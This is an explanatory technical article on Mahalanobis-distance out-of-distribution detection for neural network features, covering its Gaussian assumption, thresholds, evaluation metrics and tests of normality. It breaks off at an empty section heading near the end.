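# The Gaussian assumption in Mahalanobis out-of-distribution detection, and what happens to it when network layers are combined

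## Background: features, covariance and distance from the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine learning model's training data. Inputs that come from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID). One common method takes the numbers that a neural network computes internally for its training data, summarises them with a mean and a covariance matrix, and flags a new input when its numbers are far from the mean in Mahalanobis distance. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced this distance in *On the generalized distance in Statistics* (1936). It allows for data that spread more widely in some directions than in others. The usual justification is that the internal numbers follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve.

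### Why a classifier needs a detector

Most classifiers rely on the assumption that test data come from the same distribution as training data, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption. Nothing guarantees that this holds once a system is in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to tell cats from dogs, which classifies an airplane as "cat" or "dog" because those are its only possible outputs.

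A network's confidence is an obvious but unreliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier's final step produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Exponentials grow quickly, so a modest difference between logits can produce a probability near 1: with two classes and logits of 5 and 0, the first class gets 99.3%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average confidence of 91%. A real digit still received a higher confidence than a noise image about 90% of the time, but a confidence of 91% on a single input would give no reason to suspect noise.

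Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that the probability a ReLU network assigns to its top class approaches 100% as an input moves away from the origin along almost any straight line. A ReLU network alternates linear maps with a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. This divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input moving outward eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the logits change at a constant rate, and the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows without limit. The theorem requires a mild condition on the weights and an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Where the theorem applies,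 a detector that uses only the network's outputs cannot catch these inputs.

One response is to retrain the network to be less confident, but this is often impractical. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) points out that the strongest models have usually been trained on very large datasets, some of them not public. Post-hoc detectors leave the trained network unchanged. They compute a single number for each input, the score, and compare it with a threshold. With Mahalanobis distance, a high score means an unfamiliar input, so the detector rejects inputs that score above the threshold. Some detectors instead score similarity to the training data and reject inputs with low scores, as in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022). The surrounding system handles rejected inputs, for example by calling in a person, switching to a safe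 state or declining to answer.

This convenience leaves post-hoc methods dependent on whatever the training produced. They cannot repair training errors, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) notes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports that, across 21 post-hoc detectors applied to 56 differently trained ResNet-50 image classifiers, classification accuracy did not reliably predict how well the detectors worked. A result for one detector on one network is therefore weak evidence about the detector in general.

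### Layers and feature vectors

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. The list of numbers that a layer produces for an input is its feature vector, also called a representation or embedding. For example, BERT-base, the smaller version of the language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018), has 12 layers, and each produces 768 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. BERT also places a special marker at the start of every text. To classify a whole text, Devlin and colleagues take the 768 numbers that the last layer produces at that marker and multiply them by a matrix with one row per class. This gives one number per class, called a logit.

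The layer just before the logits has two names in the literature. Researchers working on image classifiers usually call it the penultimate layer, because the logits come after it. Colombo and colleagues call it the last layer, because they count only the layers of BERT's encoder, which precedes classification. It is the standard place to measure Mahalanobis distance, because by then the network has discarded much of the raw input and kept what helps to separate the classes.

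That selectivity also limits every detector that works on features, because no formula applied to a feature vector, Gaussian or otherwise, can separate two inputs that share that vector. Li and colleagues trained a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it with dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped heavily. A dog image had a larger Mahalanobis distance than an image from the training classes only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

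Other layers may retain information that the last layer has lost. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) computes Mahalanobis distance and two other scores at every layer of a text encoder adapted to classify the sentiment of sentences, and tests them on several kinds of OOD text. The quality of detection varied a good deal from layer to layer, the pattern changed with the OOD data, and the last layer was rarely the best. The best layer therefore depends on OOD inputs that aren't known in advance, which is a reason to use several layers.

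Layers can be combined in two basic ways. Feature aggregation merges the layers' vectors and then computes one score. For BERT-base, concatenating the 12 vectors (laying them end to end) gives a vector of 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers, while averaging them position by position gives a vector of 768. Score aggregation computes a score at each layer and then combines the 12 scores.

### Mean, covariance and Mahalanobis distance

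Let n training inputs have feature vectors x₁, …, xₙ, each a column of d numbers, and let μ be the average of these vectors. The covariance matrix Σ is the d × d matrix found by averaging the products (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ over the training inputs, where ᵀ turns a column into a row. Its diagonal entries are variances, which measure how widely each feature spreads around its mean. The off-diagonal entry in row j and column k is the covariance of features j and k. It is positive if they tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they have no linear relation. For one layer of BERT-base, Σ contains 768 variances and 294,528 distinct covariances.

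A multivariate Gaussian with this mean and covariance matrix has the density

p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) · det(Σ)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)).

Here det(Σ) is the determinant of Σ and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. The point x occurs only in the exponent, in an expression that is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ).

Under a Gaussian, the density at a point depends only on its D² and falls as D² rises. Points of equal D² form an ellipse around the mean, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. In *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017) describe the distance without mentioning the Gaussian, as how far a point is from the centre of the data cloud relative to the cloud's size and shape.

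Take two features with mean (0, 0), variances 4 and 1, and no correlation. The standard deviations, the square roots of the variances, are 2 and 1. Compare the points (2, 0) and (0, 2). Both lie at a Euclidean (ordinary straight-line) distance of 2 from the mean. With a diagonal Σ, inverting the matrix just inverts each variance, so

- for (2, 0), D² = 2²/4 + 0²/1 = 1;
- for (0, 2), D² = 0²/4 + 2²/1 = 4.

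The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, in a direction where the data often vary that much. The second is two standard deviations from the mean. If the data are Gaussian, the density at the first point is exp(1.5), or about 4.5, times the density at the second.

D² also accounts for correlation. Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, so that the two features usually rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) fits this pattern and has a D² of about 1.1, while (1, −1) has a D² of 10 because one feature is high when the other is low. Checking each feature separately would miss the second point, since each coordinate is only one standard deviation from the mean.

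Calculating D² requires only a mean and an invertible covariance matrix, so the data need not be Gaussian. Interpreting the result as a density or a probability adds the Gaussian assumption. Lee, Lee and colleagues interpret it this way in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which introduced the score to OOD detection and uses one Gaussian for each class.

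### Whitening and changes of coordinates

Whitening is a linear rescaling after which the data have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, give the condition that a matrix W must satisfy to do this: WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. Apply such a matrix to a centred point to get z = W(x − μ). The squared Euclidean length of z is

zᵀz = (x − μ)ᵀWᵀW(x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) = D².

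Mahalanobis distance is therefore Euclidean distance after whitening. In the example with variances 4 and 1, whitening halves the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. The point (2, 0) moves to (1, 0) and (0, 2) does not move, so their squared lengths are 1 and 4, matching the earlier values of D². Infinitely many matrices satisfy the condition, because whitened data remains white when rotated. Rotations preserve lengths, so the choice of matrix does not affect D².

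Whitening also fixes the average of D² over the training data at d, whatever their distribution, because each of the d whitened coordinates has variance 1. In the two-dimensional example the average is 2, so an OOD input at (2, 0), with a D² of 1, would look more typical than the average training input. The rescaling shrinks directions in which the training data vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little. This helps detection when OOD inputs stand out in the low-variance directions and hurts it when they stand out in the high-variance ones.

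A related property is that D² does not depend on the units or axes in which someone records the features. Replace every x by y = Ax + b, where A is an invertible matrix and b a fixed vector. The new mean is Aμ + b and the new covariance matrix is AΣAᵀ. The squared distance in the new coordinates is

(x − μ)ᵀAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹A(x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹A⁻¹A(x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ),

because each A cancels against its inverse. Statisticians call this affine invariance, and *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control* (2016) states it for every full-rank square matrix A. Multiplying one layer's features by 100 before concatenation would let that layer dominate a Euclidean distance and would leave D² exactly as it was. The guarantee covers only changes that one can undo. Averaging 12 layers is linear, but the average does not determine the 12 vectors that went into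 it, so D² after averaging can differ from D² before.

### Measuring how well a score works

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 1% of inputs are OOD, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. Researchers mostly report AUROC and FPR95 instead. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a random ID input. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation, and it doesn't require choosing a threshold. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs.

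Suppose a test set contains 20 ID inputs, whose D² values are the integers from 1 to 20, and four OOD inputs, with values of 12.5, 18.5, 25 and 40. The OOD input at 12.5 scores higher than 12 of the ID inputs, the one at 18.5 higher than 18, and the other two higher than all 20. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 70 of the 80 possible pairs of one OOD and one ID input, so AUROC is 87.5%. A threshold of 19.5 accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs, or 95%, but it also accepts the OOD inputs at 12.5 and 18.5. That is half of the OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 50% despite the fairly high AUROC.

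Papers differ on which class counts as positive, and the choice changes FPR95. Müller and Hein treat ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Lee and colleagues do the same but report the share of OOD inputs rejected at that threshold, so their 90.9% in one test corresponds to an FPR95 of 9.1%. Colombo and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. They set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and then count false alarms among ID inputs. The example has only four OOD inputs, so reaching 95% means catching all four, and the threshold must drop below 12.5. It then rejects the ID inputs from 13 to 20, which is 8 of 20, so FPR95 under this convention is 40%. AUROC is the same under either convention, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged. In the example it stays at 87.5%.

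### The question about combined layers

Colombo and colleagues tried both concatenating and averaging layers in text classifiers, and found that Mahalanobis distance detected OOD inputs less well with either method than with the last layer alone. A score based on data depth, which measures how central a point is in a distribution, improved with the same merged features. They suggested that the Gaussian assumption might be too strong when layers are combined. This is plausible, but their comparison does not isolate that cause, and at least two others could explain the results. The covariance matrix of the merged features may be poorly estimated, which can happen even if the features are perfectly Gaussian. The rescaling in Mahalanobis distance may also shrink the directions in which OOD inputs differ, even if the features are Gaussian and the covariance matrix is exactly right.

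A score computed without fitting a Gaussian addresses the first problem, a better estimate of Σ addresses the second, and a different weighting of directions addresses the third. The choice among these remedies depends on what the Gaussian model contributes to the score and on whether that contribution remains when layers are combined.

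## How a Gaussian model becomes a score, and what the assumption is needed for

### The detector at a single layer

Lee and colleagues start from a trained classifier and its labelled training data. They collect the feature vector x that the penultimate layer produces for each of the n training inputs and fit one Gaussian to each class. Class c has n_c inputs, whose feature vectors have mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c. The detector keeps all C class means but merges the covariance matrices into one:

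Σ = (n₁Σ₁ + n₂Σ₂ + … + n_CΣ_C) / n.

This is the tied covariance. It describes how inputs spread around their own class mean, so the gaps between classes do not inflate it. For a new input with feature vector x, the detector computes a squared distance to every class and keeps the smallest:

D_c²(x) = (x − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ_c), s(x) = min over c of D_c²(x).

The detector rejects the input if s(x) exceeds a threshold. Lee and colleagues use −s(x) instead, so their score is high for familiar inputs.

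Under the model, the log density of class c at x is −½D_c²(x) plus a constant that all classes share, so the nearest class also has the highest density. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) uses the same identity with a single Gaussian for each layer of a language model and reports the negative log-likelihood instead of the distance. With several classes, the overall density of the training data is an average of the class densities, while s(x) uses only the nearest class. The difference is small, since for ten equally common classes the log of the average is at most log 10, or about 2.3, below the log density of the nearest class.

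Lee and colleagues tested this on a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and cats), with house-number photographs from the SVHN dataset as OOD inputs. The single-layer score reached an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for the network's softmax confidence and 96.7% for ODIN, a refined softmax score. It rose to 98.3% when they first shifted each test image's pixels slightly in the direction that lowers its distance. Their full method also takes a weighted sum of scores from several layers.

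### The argument from softmax

The reason Lee and colleagues give for expecting Gaussian features is a link between Gaussian classes and the softmax function. Let q_c be the share of inputs that belong to class c. If the classes are Gaussian with a tied covariance, Bayes' rule gives the probability of class c as

P(c | x) = q_c exp(−½D_c²(x)) / [q₁ exp(−½D₁²(x)) + … + q_C exp(−½D_C²(x))].

Multiplying out the squared distance gives

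D_c²(x) = xᵀΣ⁻¹x − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹x + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The term xᵀΣ⁻¹x is the same for every class, so it cancels between the numerator and the denominator. What remains is

P(c | x) = exp(w_cᵀx + b_c) / [exp(w₁ᵀx + b₁) + … + exp(w_Cᵀx + b_C)],

with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log q_c. This is a softmax over linear logits, the same form as the last step of an ordinary classifier. The tied covariance is essential here. If each class had its own covariance matrix, the quadratic terms would differ between classes and the logits would no longer be linear.

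The detector relies on the cancelled term, which has no effect on the softmax probabilities. Suppose two equally common classes, A with mean (0, 0) and B with mean (6, 0), have a tied covariance with variances 4 and 1 and no correlation. The log-odds of A over B are 4.5 − 1.5x₁, which does not involve the second coordinate. The points (0, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 30) therefore all get a 98.9% probability of belonging to A, while their scores s(x) are 0, 9 and 900. The point (3, 0), halfway between the class means, gets a 50% probability and a score of 2.25.

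A softmax classifier with linear log-odds does not imply that the classes are Gaussian. Multiplying every class density by the same positive function of x, then rescaling each to integrate to 1, changes the ratios between classes only by constants, which the biases b_c can absorb. The weights stay the same, and the classes can have almost any shape. *Estimation of Non-Normalized Mixture Models and Clustering Using Deep Representation* (2018) similarly concludes that a softmax classifier implicitly assumes an exponential family, a broad group of distributions that includes the Gaussian. Lakkapragada (2026), in *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis*, derives the log-odds for several other members of this group. They are linear in x for exponential, Poisson and Bernoulli classes, and for gamma classes that share a known shape parameter.

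Suppose a single feature follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 in class A and mean 2 in class B, and the two classes are equally common. Their densities are exp(−x) and ½exp(−x/2), so the log-odds of B over A are x/2 − log 2. Two equally common Gaussian classes with variance 1 and means of about 1.14 and 1.64 have the same log-odds at every x, so a classifier trained on either dataset would learn the same function. Yet about 5% of class B lies above x = 6 in the exponential case, compared with fewer than one input in 100,000 in the Gaussian case. A detector that assumed the wrong distribution would badly misjudge which inputs are rare.

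However, some families of class distributions do not produce softmax probabilities. *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality* (2022) replaces the Gaussian classes with a heavy-tailed form based on the Cauchy distribution and gets a different function. In a two-class example, its probabilities return to one half far from the data. Softmax probabilities therefore rule out some class distributions, but they do not imply that the classes are Gaussian.

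Lee and colleagues write only that the features "might also follow the class-conditional Gaussian distribution", and Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, point out that Lee and colleagues give no theoretical proof. Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, note that even a valid argument would cover only the final layer, on which the softmax acts. It would give no reason to expect Gaussian features in earlier layers, or in a vector made by merging them.

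### What the supporting evidence can show

For empirical support, Lee and colleagues also assigned each test image to the class with the smallest D_c², which matched the softmax classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This surprised them because a classifier built from fitted class distributions usually does worse than one trained directly. They also plotted the CIFAR-10 features with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close, and the ten classes formed clearly separate groups.

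Neither result shows whether the classes are Gaussian. t-SNE does not preserve the shape or relative spread of a cluster, so the plot shows little more than that the classes are separable. Accuracy depends on which class is nearest, and a model that assumes the wrong distribution often still picks the right class. In Lakkapragada's simulations with exponential classes, the tied-Gaussian classifier was right 68.9% of the time and a classifier built on the true distribution was right 69.2% of the time. With Poisson classes, both scored 82.2%. The wrong assumption had a larger effect on the probabilities. On exponential data, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 5.8 percentage points for the Gaussian model and 2.4 for the correct one.

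Ahuja and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and fitted Gaussians to the features of its layers, using either one covariance shared by all classes (tied) or a separate covariance for each class. One layer in from the output, both versions classified 98.6% of digits correctly, but the tied model detected clothing images with an AUROC of only 75.3%, compared with 93.5% for the separate one.

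Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, explain how this can happen. They split the 512 final features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 into principal components, perpendicular directions sorted by how much the data vary along them. A classifier using only the first 9 components was right 94.1% of the time, the same as with all 512. Using the other 503, it was right only 20.5% of the time. Removing the first 9 components barely changed the detection of SVHN images. A single Gaussian fitted to all classes together had an AUROC of 93.92% with all 512 components and 93.94% without the first 9.

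Kamoi and Kobayashi call their choice of 9 arbitrary, but 9 is also the maximum number of linear combinations of the features that determine the differences between ten linear logits. A softmax classifier for ten classes can therefore ignore how its features are distributed in the remaining 503 directions, and its accuracy doesn't measure that distribution. The detector gets most of its power from those directions, at least on these datasets.

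### Relative Mahalanobis distance

A variant of the score makes heavier use of the Gaussian model. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, were concerned with OOD inputs that resemble the training data, such as CIFAR-10 images shown to a network trained on CIFAR-100. They fit one more Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the labels, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. Let D₀² be the squared distance from it. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

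RMD(x) = min over c of [D_c²(x) − D₀²(x)] = s(x) − D₀²(x).

If p_c and p₀ are the two kinds of fitted density, then

log p_c(x) − log p₀(x) = −½[D_c²(x) − D₀²(x)] + ½ log(det Σ₀ / det Σ).

The last term is the same for every input and class, so ranking inputs by RMD is equivalent to ranking them by the ratio of their likelihood under the best-fitting class to their likelihood under the background model. The class and background models cannot both be right, since a mixture of Gaussians with different means is not Gaussian. Ren and colleagues use the background model to represent what the classes have in common.

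Splitting D² into contributions from each principal direction explains why it helps to subtract D₀², the squared distance under the background fit. If λ_j is the variance in direction j and l_j is the input's coordinate along it, then D² is the sum of l_j²/λ_j. With CIFAR-100 as training data, CIFAR-10 images were distinguishable in the 120 directions of largest variance. In the other directions, ID and OOD inputs had about the same average contribution, and the sum of these contributions was large enough to hide the difference in the first 120. In a direction where all classes share a mean, the class fit and the background fit nearly agree, so subtracting D₀² removes that direction's contribution. The subtraction raised AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%.

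Relative Mahalanobis distance can also improve detection when the features are Gaussian. Ren and colleagues showed this in a simulation with data drawn from Gaussians, where the OOD inputs differed from the training data only in the first coordinate. Plain Mahalanobis distance reached 83.1% and the relative version 100%. The plain score did worse because it gave equal weight to many directions that carried no information. They also replaced the Gaussians on the CIFAR features with a normalizing flow, a neural density model that can fit other shapes. The flow's class densities alone raised the result from 74.9% to 76.1%, and subtracting a background flow raised it to 78.3%, so here a more flexible density helped less than a different weighting of directions.

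The gain from using the relative distance depends on the network and the OOD data. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pre-trained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the plain distance did slightly better than the relative one, 94.4% against 93.1%. Low-variance directions helped detect Kamoi and Kobayashi's house numbers but obscured the signal for Ren and colleagues' near-OOD images. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) again reports that the plain score has trouble with similar inputs, in this case for an 18-layer ResNet.

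### Four uses and what each requires

Whether the Gaussian assumption matters depends on what someone wants from D². The requirements for four common uses are quite different:

- A distance that exists at all requires finite variances and an invertible covariance matrix.
- An ordering of inputs that matches their density requires elliptical classes of one shape.
- A threshold taken from the chi-squared distribution requires Gaussian classes.
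- A threshold taken from the scores of held-out normal inputs requires only that those inputs and the new ones are exchangeable.

Whether the covariance matrix is invertible depends mostly on having enough data. A covariance matrix estimated from n inputs around one mean has rank at most n − 1, so 500 inputs per class are too few to give an invertible matrix for 768 features. Tying the covariance across ten such classes pools 5,000 inputs, which is enough, and Ahuja and colleagues name this as an advantage of tying.

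Even without any assumption about the distribution's shape, the distance gives some information about how rare an input is. The squared distance D² from a single mean averages d, the number of features, over the data, and by Markov's inequality a non-negative quantity exceeds 20 times its average at most 5% of the time. For 768 features, a threshold of 15,360 therefore flags at most 5% of normal inputs. This bound is too loose to be of much practical use.

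A smaller distance always means a higher density if every class has a density of the form k · g(D_c²), where the constant k and the decreasing function g are the same for all classes. The class with the smallest distance then has the highest density. The Gaussian has this form, with g(u) = exp(−u/2), but so do many other elliptical distributions.

The assumption that classes share a covariance matters as much as the form of g. If two Gaussian classes of one feature have variances 1 and 100, and a point lies two standard deviations from each mean, D² is 4 for both classes, but the narrow class has ten times the density of the wide one at that point. Ahuja and colleagues therefore use the full log-likelihood when each class has its own covariance, which for Gaussians means ranking by D_c² + log det(Σ_c). Müller and Hein list normally distributed classes and a common covariance as separate assumptions,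 and find that some networks violate both.

### The chi-squared threshold

If x comes from a Gaussian with known mean and covariance, whitening turns it into d independent standard normal numbers, and D² is the sum of their squares. D² therefore has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, whose standard deviation is √(2d). To flag a share α of in-distribution inputs, one sets the threshold at the value that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α. The Gaussian assumption is attractive because it lets one set this threshold without held-out data.

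Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) use this rule in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to flag unusual screens in Atari games. They fit one Gaussian for each action the game-playing network can choose, and justify the threshold by assuming that the features are Gaussian. They state that the smallest class distance follows a chi-squared distribution, but this holds only for the distance to the input's own class. The smallest distance can't be larger than that one, so any error reduces false alarms.

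Data from a multivariate t distribution show what happens when the shape is wrong and everything else is right. This distribution is elliptical, with heavier tails than the Gaussian, and its degrees of freedom ν control how heavy they are. To draw from it with ν = 5, take a Gaussian vector z with mean zero and covariance S, draw a number W from a chi-squared distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, and set x = μ + z√(5/W). The covariance of x is Σ = (5/3)S. Suppose that there are 768 features, as in one layer of BERT-base, and that μ and Σ are known exactly. Then

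D² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) = (3/5) · (5/W) · zᵀS⁻¹z = 3Q/W,

where Q = zᵀS⁻¹z is chi-squared with 768 degrees of freedom. The 95% point of that distribution is 833.6, so the rule flags an input when 3Q/W > 833.6. Q has an average of 768 and a standard deviation of only 39, so replacing it by its average changes little:

P(3Q/W > 833.6) ≈ P(W < 3 × 768 / 833.6) = P(W < 2.764) ≈ 26.4%.

Letting Q vary changes the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A threshold meant to flag 5% of normal inputs flags about 26% of them.

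The error grows with the number of dimensions. With two features and the same ν, the 95% point is 5.99 and the rule flags 6.4% of normal inputs, close to the target. With 9,216 features, the length of BERT-base's 12 layers concatenated, it would flag about 29%. The D² of a Gaussian vector concentrates around d as d grows, so for 768 features the threshold is only 8.5% above the average. The factor 1/W scales all coordinates of a t vector together, so this variation does not average out however many features there are.

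The ordering, meanwhile, is intact. Written in terms of D², the density of this t distribution is

p(x) = constant × (1 + D²/3)^(−386.5),

where 386.5 is (5 + 768)/2. It falls steadily as D² rises, so sorting inputs by D² sorts them by density. The only thing wrong is the position of the threshold, which should be at about 2,010 to flag 5%.

Even when D² orders inputs correctly, detection can be harder than it would be with Gaussian data. If the data were Gaussian, an OOD input with a D² of 1,000 would score higher than practically every in-distribution input, but in the t example about 19% of in-distribution inputs score higher than it does. Replacing D² with the true t density would not change that percentage, because both put the inputs in the same order.

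Chi-squared thresholds have also failed on real features. Rippel and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to image features for industrial inspection and set a threshold that should have flagged 0.3% of the defect-free images. With one network, it flagged 99.8%. They then enlarged the training set with altered copies of the images and kept only the components that held 99% of the variance, which lowered the rate to 5.8%. They attribute the mismatch to scarce training data, and the improvement supports this explanation. However, their experiment does not separate the effect of a poor covariance estimate from that of a non-Gaussian shape. In the t example, the covariance is exact, so the whole error comes from the shape.

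### Thresholds from held-out scores

The usual alternative is to score a set of normal inputs that were not used to fit the means and covariance, and to set the threshold from their scores. With 999 such inputs, the threshold could be the 950th smallest score. If these inputs and a new normal input are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, apart from ties. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The new score exceeds the threshold only if it is in the top 50, which has a probability of 5%. Conformal p-values build on the same argument.

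The guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the feature distribution or on how well the score works. Random scores would also give 5% false alarms, but would catch only 5% of OOD inputs. In the t example, the threshold would be near 2,010 even if nobody knew that the data follow a t distribution. The inputs used to set the threshold do have to be held out, because the fit adapts to the training data and new inputs tend to lie further from the mean. If the normal inputs change after deployment, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

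In the tests by Colombo and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance got worse when layers were merged. A badly placed chi-squared cut-off cannot explain this, because neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on that cut-off. If the Gaussian assumption caused the result, it more likely did so by making the score rank inputs poorly. For that to happen, the classes would have to be far from elliptical, or too different in shape for a single covariance matrix to describe.

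## Are the features of a single layer Gaussian?

Researchers have checked the Gaussian assumption in image classifiers by plotting the features along single directions, measuring the lengths of feature vectors, comparing the covariance matrices of different classes, and running formal tests of normality. Some networks depart greatly from the assumption and others only slightly. The size of the departure poorly predicts how well Mahalanobis distance detects OOD inputs.

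### Quantile plots and feature norms

A multivariate Gaussian is Gaussian along every direction, so one can project a class's features onto a direction and examine the resulting numbers. To make a quantile plot, one subtracts the class mean, divides by the standard deviation, sorts the values, and plots them against the standard normal quantiles at the same ranks. Gaussian data give a straight diagonal line, and heavy tails bend it at the ends. For example, in a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, 2.5% of the data exceed 1.99, almost the same as the normal 1.96, but 0.1% exceed 4.56, compared with 3.09 for the normal.

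The second check uses the norm of a feature vector, its Euclidean length, which barely varies for a Gaussian with many comparable directions. Choose axes along the eigenvectors of Σ, so that the coordinates are independent and x_j = μ_j + √λ_j z_j, where λ_j is the variance in direction j and z_j is standard normal. Then

x_j² = μ_j² + 2μ_j√λ_j z_j + λ_j z_j².

Here z_j has variance 1, z_j² has variance 2, and the two are uncorrelated because z_j³ averages zero. The variance of x_j² is therefore 4μ_j²λ_j + 2λ_j², and adding up the coordinates gives

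Var(‖x‖²) = 2 tr(Σ²) + 4μᵀΣμ,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For 1,024 independent standard normal coordinates, ‖x‖² has mean 1,024 and variance 2,048, or a standard deviation of 45. The norm is therefore 32, give or take 45/(2 × 32) ≈ 0.7.

Feature norms can show departures from a Gaussian that are hard to see along any single direction. Suppose the features of a class have mean zero in each of 1,024 directions, with a standard deviation of 0.9 for half the inputs and 1.1 for the other half. Along any one direction the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised values, is 3.12, close to the Gaussian value of 3. But the norms form two separate groups, around 28.8 and 35.2.

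Norms concentrate less when a few directions hold most of the variance. In the ResNet that Kamoi and Kobayashi studied, 9 of 512 principal components hold about 70% of the variance. If those nine shared that 70% equally and the other components shared the rest equally, the norm of a zero-mean Gaussian vector would vary by about 17%, compared with 2% for 1,024 equal directions. A fair check is therefore to compare the observed norms with norms simulated from the fitted Gaussian.

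### Class covariances and formal tests

The tied covariance is a separate assumption. To check it, Müller and Hein whiten the features with the shared covariance Σ. A class with covariance Σ_i then has variance 1 + uᵀA_iu along a unit direction u, where A_i = Σ^(−1/2)(Σ_i − Σ)Σ^(−1/2). They average the squared deviation over all directions,

E[(uᵀA_iu)²] = [2 tr(A_i²) + tr(A_i)²] / [d(d + 2)],

and then over classes. The result is 0 if all classes share one covariance matrix, and 0.25 if every class has 50% more or 50% less variance than Σ in all directions. With over 1,000 training images per class, sampling noise would add only about 0.002 for Gaussian features.

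Formal tests check whether the data could have come from an exact Gaussian. Mardia's test uses skewness and a multivariate kurtosis, the average of (D²)² over the data. For a Gaussian this average is d(d + 2), and an estimate from n inputs has a standard error of about √(8d(d + 2)/n). With 768 features and a million inputs, the Gaussian value is 591,360 and the standard error is about 2.2. A multivariate t distribution with 20,000 degrees of freedom looks Gaussian on any plot, but its kurtosis is higher by about 59, or 27 standard errors, so the test rejects it. Yet a chi-squared threshold meant to flag 5% of inputs would flag about 5.3% of those drawn from this distribution.

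Real features are never exactly Gaussian, so with a large enough sample, a normality test will reject them almost regardless of whether the departure matters. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applied the Shapiro–Wilk test to the logits of a network trained on handwritten digits, using 5,000 values of the correct class's logit for each digit. The test statistic W was between 0.983 and 0.998, close to the value of 1 that a straight quantile plot would give, but every p-value was below 0.00005.

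*Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) also warns that Mardia's test can reject normality for large sets of image features because of harmless deviations. It recommends drawing the fitted Gaussians as ellipses over a t-SNE plot, but t-SNE distorts the shapes of clusters, so this check is weak too.

The value of W is more informative than the p-value. For each layer of a DenseNet, a convolutional image classifier, *Igeood* (2022) computes W for each class and coordinate separately, then averages the values. W was close to 1 in the hidden layers, but the penultimate layer, where detectors usually measure Mahalanobis distance, sometimes fit a Gaussian less well. Testing coordinates one at a time can't establish joint normality, as the example with two groups of norms shows.

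### Heavy tails in large image classifiers

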